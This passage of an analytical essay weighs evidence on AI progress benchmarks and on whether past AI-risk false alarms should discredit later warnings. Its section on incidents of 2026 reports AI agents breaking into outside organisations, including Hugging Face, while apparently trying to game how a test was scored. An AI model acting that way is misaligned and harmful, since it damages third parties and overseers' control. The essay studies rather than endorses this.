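Progress on some of those measurements has been extremely fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation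 said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole, but the errors can't explain most of a rise that large.

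METR's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts a model's chance of success at 50 or 80 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by the start of 2026, up from about threefold before 2024.

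The same post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the computing budget, so companies could increase it quickly without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, they can't keep doing that.

The longest horizons are also hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in a version from before November 2026, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions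 of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This explains some of the apparent speed of earlier progress. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with task length, so more recent gains can't be discounted in the same way.

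### Work that is harder to check

Most AI tests are limited worlds, like Winograd's table, because they consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark. METR tried to test a wider range of tasks in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

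Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation. It works well when a program can check an answer immediately, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research topic, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that running experiments is easier for AI than interpreting them.

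Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the tests with AI companies' published figures about their own work. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from test results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full ten times would still leave a gap of three to four times.

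The chance of failure also grows with the length of a job, as it does for a self-driving car that has to pass many junctions. The best score in 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, was 72.6 per cent. A system with that success rate would complete a job of five such tasks only about 20 per cent of the time, if failures were independent. Newer systems are probably better.

Software companies have a related problem turning more code into more products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers.

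A METR investigation of Anthropic found something similar on a larger scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet since October 2025, test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, and the first is self-reported, but even a 1.9-fold acceleration would be remarkable. METR attributed most of it to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Naam mentions that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs may explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle this because METR's published report is heavily redacted.

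### Marcus's ten limits

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), written before large language models existed, listed ten limits of deep learning. Nearly all of them include the words "thus far", so they were claims about the systems of 2018. Marcus also claimed, more boldly, that deep learning might be approaching a wall and that AGI would require other techniques as well.

| Limit | Marcus's example | Present language models |
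|---|---|---|
| It needs huge amounts of data | People learn the invented word "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | They can use a new word after one definition, but their training takes trillions of tokens |
| It transfers poorly to new situations | A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when somebody changed the height of the paddle | Much better, as ARC-AGI-3 suggests |
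| It has no natural way to handle nested structure | Sentences with clauses inside clauses | They read and write such sentences, and long computer programs |
| It struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | They handle these sentences well, but open-ended judgement is weaker |
| It is opaque | Nobody can say what most of a network's parts do | Still largely true, although researchers can explain some parts |
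| It makes little use of prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | They answer such questions from what they learned in training |
| It can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Taller children know more words, but growing taller doesn't teach them words | They can explain the difference, but people dispute how well they reason about new cases |
| It presumes a stable world | Google's flu forecasts failed in 2013 | Their training stops at some date, but they can look up newer facts |
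| Its answers can't be fully trusted | A program mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Still true |
| It is hard to engineer with | Nobody can guarantee that a system will work in new circumstances | Still true |

Language models have largely overcome the limits on nested structure and prior knowledge, at least in practice, and they handle Marcus's examples of inference. They have partly overcome the limits on data, transfer, causal reasoning and adapting to a changing world. The other three limits concern whether people can understand and rely on a system, and there has been little progress on them. They are good reasons to doubt that a product will be ready on time, but poor reasons to dismiss warnings of danger, since many of those warnings describe a powerful system that nobody understands or can fully trust.

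A forecaster who took the wall to mean that deep learning would soon stop improving would have been badly wrong. Whether AGI requires other techniques is harder to judge. Many AI products now combine a neural network with web search and ordinary software, so Marcus could say that developers have begun to follow his advice.

An experiment he ran in 1997 shows what is still in dispute. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some they hadn't seen, but failed on odd ones. Given 1111 (15), they answered 1110 (14), because every number in their training had ended in 0.

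A present language model can repeat the number 15, but its training text is full of odd numbers. Scaling may have enabled models to generalise beyond their training data, or it may have expanded that data until it covers nearly all ordinary tasks. These explanations predict different results on tasks unlike anything in the data. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to using such tasks, and Astra's score favours the first explanation. But companies can train models on similar games, so the score doesn't rule out the second.

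### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton had always believed in neural networks, but he used to think that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he no longer thought so. He had been comparing language models with the brain. A model with perhaps a trillion connections seemed to store far more facts than a person with about a hundred trillion, so he thought backpropagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. Copies of a model can also train on different material and share what they learn, which people can do only slowly, by talking.

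The first comparison leaves out how much text the models were trained on. A person reaches adult intelligence with a tiny fraction of that text, as Marcus's point about data implies. Hinton's argument about sharing doesn't have this weakness.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had been a sceptic for much longer. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue later proved him wrong. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When they asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date. A year later he said in a podcast interview that his beliefs were collapsing. He had expected anything like human thought to be centuries away, but now thought machines might overtake people within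 decades or even years.

What programs could do led both men to change views they had held publicly for years, so their reversals deserve some weight. But the researchers who recovered their optimism after reading Winograd's thesis were also persuaded by an impressive program, and they were wrong about where it would lead.

In September 2026 Yann LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. One of his arguments, from 2023, is that a model writing one token at a time will drift away from a correct answer. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37 per cent chance of being correct. This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained to reason at length often detect their mistakes and try again,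 and they now complete tasks far longer than his calculation would allow.

LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little about the physical world. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received from text. But blind children also become intelligent, so that quantity of visual data can't be essential. LeCun may well be right about robots, which have improved much less than chatbots. Whether that matters for AGI depends on how AGI is defined, since much intellectual work is done entirely on a computer. He also has a financial interest in the answer, because he left Meta to found a company pursuing a different approach.

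Marcus hasn't changed his mind either, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported.

### A path or another first step

Even if every result above is correct, scaling could still be a first step of the kind Bar-Hillel warned about, successful on most of the problem and useless for the rest. If so, AI should improve slowly at work that requires judgement even as test scores rise, and the gap between tests and real work should widen. If scaling is a path to AGI, performance on real work should follow test scores after a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work doubled every four months, as METR's original chart showed for its tests, they would reach the present test level in about 20 months.

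Naam's figures favour the first view so far. At OpenAI, the horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test trend would predict. But the figures cover only a few months at one company, whose researchers may have given the models harder work as the models improved. METR's study found no useful AI-designed tests, which also fits the first view, but scores near zero have not predicted later scores well recently. For example, models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but by September it was clear that this was not a permanent limit.

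Bouchard is much more confident than this evidence allows, giving AGI less than a 0.1 per cent chance by 2032. Bouchard argued partly that AI agents were unlikely to improve rapidly, but they have, at least on tests. Bouchard also argued that AGI will need a new approach and that nobody could get from a first idea to a finished system in seven years. In a reply to the post, Steven Byrnes pointed out that language models were the subject of a few obscure papers in 2018 and could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad seven years later. Bouchard answered that seven years of work on language models had still not produced AGI. Another commenter, titotal, added that much of today's software and equipment suits the present approach and might not help a new one.

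Byrnes is right that an approach can develop very quickly but, as Bouchard points out, it may still fall short. So AGI within a few years of a new idea is possible but not especially likely, with a probability well above 0.1 per cent.

Scaling differs from the earlier first steps in ways that count in its favour. Dostert's translation program could handle only sentences like those its designers had prepared, and Winograd's dialogue program could handle only conversations about blocks. Language models have improved at thousands of unrelated tasks, including many that their designers didn't choose, and researchers have measured how some of that improvement depends on computation. A sceptic now has to name the kind of work that models still won't be able to do after scaling, and the best candidate is judgement that nobody can quickly check.

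## Whether false alarms discredit later warnings

Warnings are harder to judge than promises. A company that promised a driverless taxi by 2021 failed if it had none by then. But someone who warns of a flood may think it has only a small chance, and if people respond by building a wall, the town stays dry and the warning looks foolish. The complaint that AI researchers have cried wolf is therefore different from the complaint that AI companies have overpromised.

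In the fable, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" several times for fun, and each time the villagers run up the hill and find nothing. When a wolf does come, they stay at home and it eats the sheep. The villagers were mostly right about the boy, who shouted whether or not there was a wolf. His shout was therefore worthless as evidence, and the chance of a wolf was the same as on any other evening. If wolves came one evening in 50, that chance was 2 per cent. The villagers needed another lookout, but they acted as if the chance were zero.

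Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how people decide whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. Anyone can claim to be honest, so advisers can build a reputation for reliability only by giving accurate information. But an adviser with bad motives can also tell the truth while little is at stake, then exploit the trust this earns by lying when a lot is at stake. A good record of small warnings therefore doesn't guarantee that a large one is honest.

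Liars and honest people who make mistakes lose credibility for different reasons. The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that people now accuse others of "crying wolf" for publicly raising any alarm about something that turned out fine, with little suggestion that they lied. Someone who was honestly wrong about one danger may be a poor judge of dangers, but has not shown bad motives.

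### How often a good alarm is false

A sensible warning system can give mostly false alarms. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does as much harm as losing 10,000. If running always works, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of 10,000 is 100.

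Suppose an animal hears a hundred noises, each with exactly a 1 per cent chance of being a lion. If it runs every time, it escapes one lion on average. The hundred runs burn 10,000 calories, as much as it would lose in one attack, so it breaks even at this threshold although an average of 99 alarms are false.

Nesse's figure of 99 per cent false alarms holds only for noises right at the threshold for running. If half the noises have a 1 per cent chance of being a lion and the other half have a 41 per cent chance, the average is 21 per cent, so 79 per cent of the alarms are false. An animal with better hearing can also run less often without taking more risk.

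A false alarm isn't enough to show that the person who raised it judged badly. Someone who thinks a new AI model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster can be right to say so, even though they should expect no disaster 98 times in 100.

The rule assumes, however, that the response always works. If running saved the animal only half the time, the threshold would double to 2 per cent. Acting on a warning can also require far more sacrifice than giving one, as when the warning is an article about AI risk and the response is to stop work on the most powerful models. The two groups of forecasters discussed earlier put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.38 and 30.5 per cent. If the catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as acting to prevent it, the threshold is 0.1 per cent and both groups should act. If it would do only a hundred times as much, the threshold is 1 per cent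 and only the second group should act.

The people who warn and the people who respond may also have different amounts to lose. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the crying-wolf essay imagined a shepherd for whom a wolf would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and neighbours for whom it would be only ten times as bad. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, he should shout and they should stay in bed. If he keeps shouting, they will pay less attention each time, until they ignore him even when a wolf is there. The simple rule leaves out this effect.

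It is also too easy to excuse a bad record this way, because anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say the chance was always small. The essay accepts that society shouldn't excuse an unlimited number of false alarms from the same person, and suggests collecting people's predictions and scoring them. If someone gives 20 unrelated warnings, each with a stated chance of 5 per cent, there is about a 36 per cent chance that none comes true (0.95 to the power of 20). With 100 such warnings, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent, so if none has come true, listeners should conclude that the warner's figures are too high.

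Warnings can be scored only if warners state a probability and a deadline, and listeners remember both. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods 2022), the villagers hear a 5 per cent chance as a claim that the wolf is coming, and give up their precautions when no wolf appears. A warner who never gives a date can't be proved wrong, but listeners then have no record to help them judge how much to trust the next warning.

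Nesse's principle is least helpful for the largest dangers. He calls it a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. If extinction is a billion times worse than the measures needed to prevent it, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough to justify acting, and someone could claim that chance for almost any frightening story. People who can't act on every such story still have to judge which dangers are more likely.

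### Shocks, salted roads and tornadoes

Psychologists and weather researchers have tested whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled some of them. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he reported that people were less afraid of a second threat after the first was cancelled. In the version he describes in *It's Now or Never*, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. The volunteers had good reason to be less afraid, since the person who had cancelled the last shock also controlled the next one. A false alarm about one AI model is weaker evidence about another model, particularly if different people gave the two warnings.

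Other experiments have found smaller effects. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a study by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants received advice to salt roads before a freeze. In the normal condition, 29 of the 45 recommendations (64 per cent) were false alarms. When there were more false alarms, participants trusted the advice less and made decisions that earned them less. But adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

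In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, people who had seen many false alarms invested less in protection after a warning, and people who had seen many missed events invested more when there was no warning. People may be fairly tolerant of false alarms about rare events. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee asked laboratory subjects how much they would pay for a warning signal. When the danger was unlikely, subjects didn't lower their offers as much as theory recommends to account for the cost of false alarms.

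The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns tornado warnings in the United States, roughly three in four of which are false alarms. The share varies from place to place, and the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to study casualties from 1986 onwards in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, even after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and for how early the warning came. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts this increase at 29 to 40 per cent. The evidence is indirect, because casualty figures don't show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it.

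Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings, asking within a month of each event what they had done. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if false alarms work as they do in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", where the villagers stay at home because they remember the boy's tricks. Perhaps people respond to their county's record without being able to report it, or counties with more false alarms differ in some other way.

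Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false alarm rate for tornado warnings didn't predict whether residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. Residents also overestimated how accurate warnings were. But on average, about 87 per cent of warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Because false alarm rates were so high in most counties, the surveys may have had too little variation to detect an effect.

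False alarms probably reduce trust a little, but the evidence on whether they make people ignore real danger is mixed. That evidence is also hard to apply to AI. One agency issues thousands of tornado warnings a year, and residents find out within the hour whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and some concern events decades away.

### What a false alarm costs the warner

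Fear of looking foolish may suppress warnings that people ought to hear. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. The money would be wasted if no virus came. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

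In another of the studies, 500 AI researchers considered a severe but unlikely risk from AI and a milder but likely one. They thought both were equally important to prepare for, but worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely one, with an average rating of 3.56 against 2.96. The situations were imagined and the differences were modest, but the answers suggest that the public record of warnings may leave out some private fears.

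Caviola and colleagues also found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said how likely the danger was. That fits with the road-salting experiment, in which giving people a probability helped them more than reducing false alarms did.

### Warnings about AI since 1951

Most of the best-known early warnings about AI gave no near date for a disaster. In a 1951 BBC talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that machines might come to think better than people. He called the danger remote but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it in ways they didn't want, too fast for them to stop it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last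 invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was wrong about when the machine would be built, but he didn't give a date for a disaster.

None of these three warnings is a false alarm, because the machines they describe had not yet been built, and no one could have expected harm from them before then. The warnings don't count as successes either, since a warning that covers a thousand years is almost impossible to prove wrong.

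Weather forecasters count hits and false alarms, but also misses, when a tornado comes without a warning, and all-clears, when they rightly gave none. A fair record for AI would likewise include the people who said there was nothing to worry about. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the conclusions of a panel that AAAI, the AI association, convened in 2009, whose experts were sceptical about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". It is too early to count that as an all-clear or a miss. Yampolskiy also lists terms that critics have used for people who warn about AI, such as "technopanic" and "fearmongers". The critics used them before knowing whether the warnings were right.

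The warning people mock most often is the one OpenAI gave about GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. At first OpenAI released only a small version, saying people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy. GPT-2 did no great harm, so OpenAI's specific worry looks like a false alarm.

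But OpenAI hadn't predicted a catastrophe, although headlines about a model "too dangerous to release" suggested it had. Withholding the full GPT-2 model for nine months had little downside, so under Nesse's rule even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. People did later use more capable models for spam and fake articles, so OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse, but that doesn't make its warning about GPT-2 correct.

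An open letter in March 2023 called on AI companies to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The companies carried on, and no disaster on the scale the letter discussed has followed. The letter didn't predict one by any date, so this isn't a failed forecast. Still, more than three years without such a disaster is some evidence that a pause was less urgent than the signatories thought. They could answer that they wanted time to prepare for later systems. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes it hard to say what would have shown that they were wrong.

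Warnings that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons are easier to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the chatbot group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the main series of laboratory tasks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

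The trial is fair evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 couldn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But only four or five people in each group finished, so it could have missed even a doubling of the success rate, and it doesn't show that the chatbots gave no help. It also didn't test newer models or trained biologists. OpenAI had raised its rating of this danger from medium to high in 2025. If that was a precaution, the trial makes the higher rating look less necessary for beginners using those models, but not foolish.

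### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Big Technology, hundreds of agents coordinated to exploit the site's security weaknesses to reach a goal in a test. METR, which published an investigation in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

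These incidents support one part of the older warnings. Wiener had worried about a machine that pursues its assigned purpose by means its makers didn't want, and the agents did roughly that. But the companies were testing hacking ability and had asked the agents to break into something. The surprise was that the agents went after systems outside the test. Causing human extinction would require much greater abilities and a much larger failure of control.

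People may also disagree about what to call such an incident. According to *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on warning systems, the public can mistake a near miss for a false alarm and vice versa. The break-ins happened, so they weren't false alarms. But calling them near misses for humanity would exaggerate the danger, because the agents appear to have been pursuing a test result and the known damage was limited.

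In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) complains that technology leaders have repeatedly warned of lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and that "None of that has come to pass." This is too strong for loss of control, since the agents had briefly acted outside their makers' control three months earlier. Jones also includes failed promises, such as Bill Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's prediction that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These are reasons to doubt technology executives' promises, but they aren't false alarms.

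Jones still thinks rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he worries that constant talk of extinction will make people ignore such risks. Big Technology similarly calls the extinction percentages guesswork but says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. The tornado research suggests Jones may overestimate how easily people stop listening to warnings, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

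### Why survival proves little

Some people find it reassuring that humanity has survived every predicted apocalypse so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) explain in *Anthropic Shadow* why this record can mislead. (The title has nothing to do with the AI company. "Anthropic" here refers to the fact that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist.)

In a thought experiment with 1,000 planets like Earth, a catastrophe strikes 500 of them over some long period and kills everyone on 450. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, the 500 that escaped and 50 that were hit but had survivors. If the people on each planet study its history, only 50 of the 550 planets, or about 9 per cent, will find a catastrophe, although it struck 50 per cent of the original 1,000. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no living person would find one in their planet's past, however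 common it was.

People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it doesn't bias estimates of risk from the historical record. But in the case of AI, survival is weak evidence of safety even without a correction. If AI had carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each of the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, humanity would still have had a 96 per cent chance of surviving. With no risk, the chance would have been 100 per cent, so survival favours the no-risk hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. Most people who warn of extinction expect it from more powerful systems than today's, so they would have predicted survival until now as confidently as their critics did.

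A sceptic can fairly object that this makes warnings of extinction nearly impossible to refute. The warner can say that survival was to be expected, and nobody would be left after an extinction to confirm the warning. Someone who announced every year that a particle accelerator was about to destroy the world could use the same defence. Weak evidence against a claim isn't evidence for it, so that person would still need a reason to think accelerators are dangerous.

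But the selection effect hides only disasters that leave no observers. Smaller disasters leave a record, as smaller asteroid impacts leave craters, and people can use it to judge how dangerous a technology is. Someone who believes AI could escape human control should therefore say in advance what lesser failures they expect, by when, and what results would make them think the risk is lower. For example, they might predict that AI agents will keep entering systems without permission even after companies add new safeguards. If several years of careful outside testing found no further break-ins, they should become less worried, because people would have survived to see any break-ins that happened.
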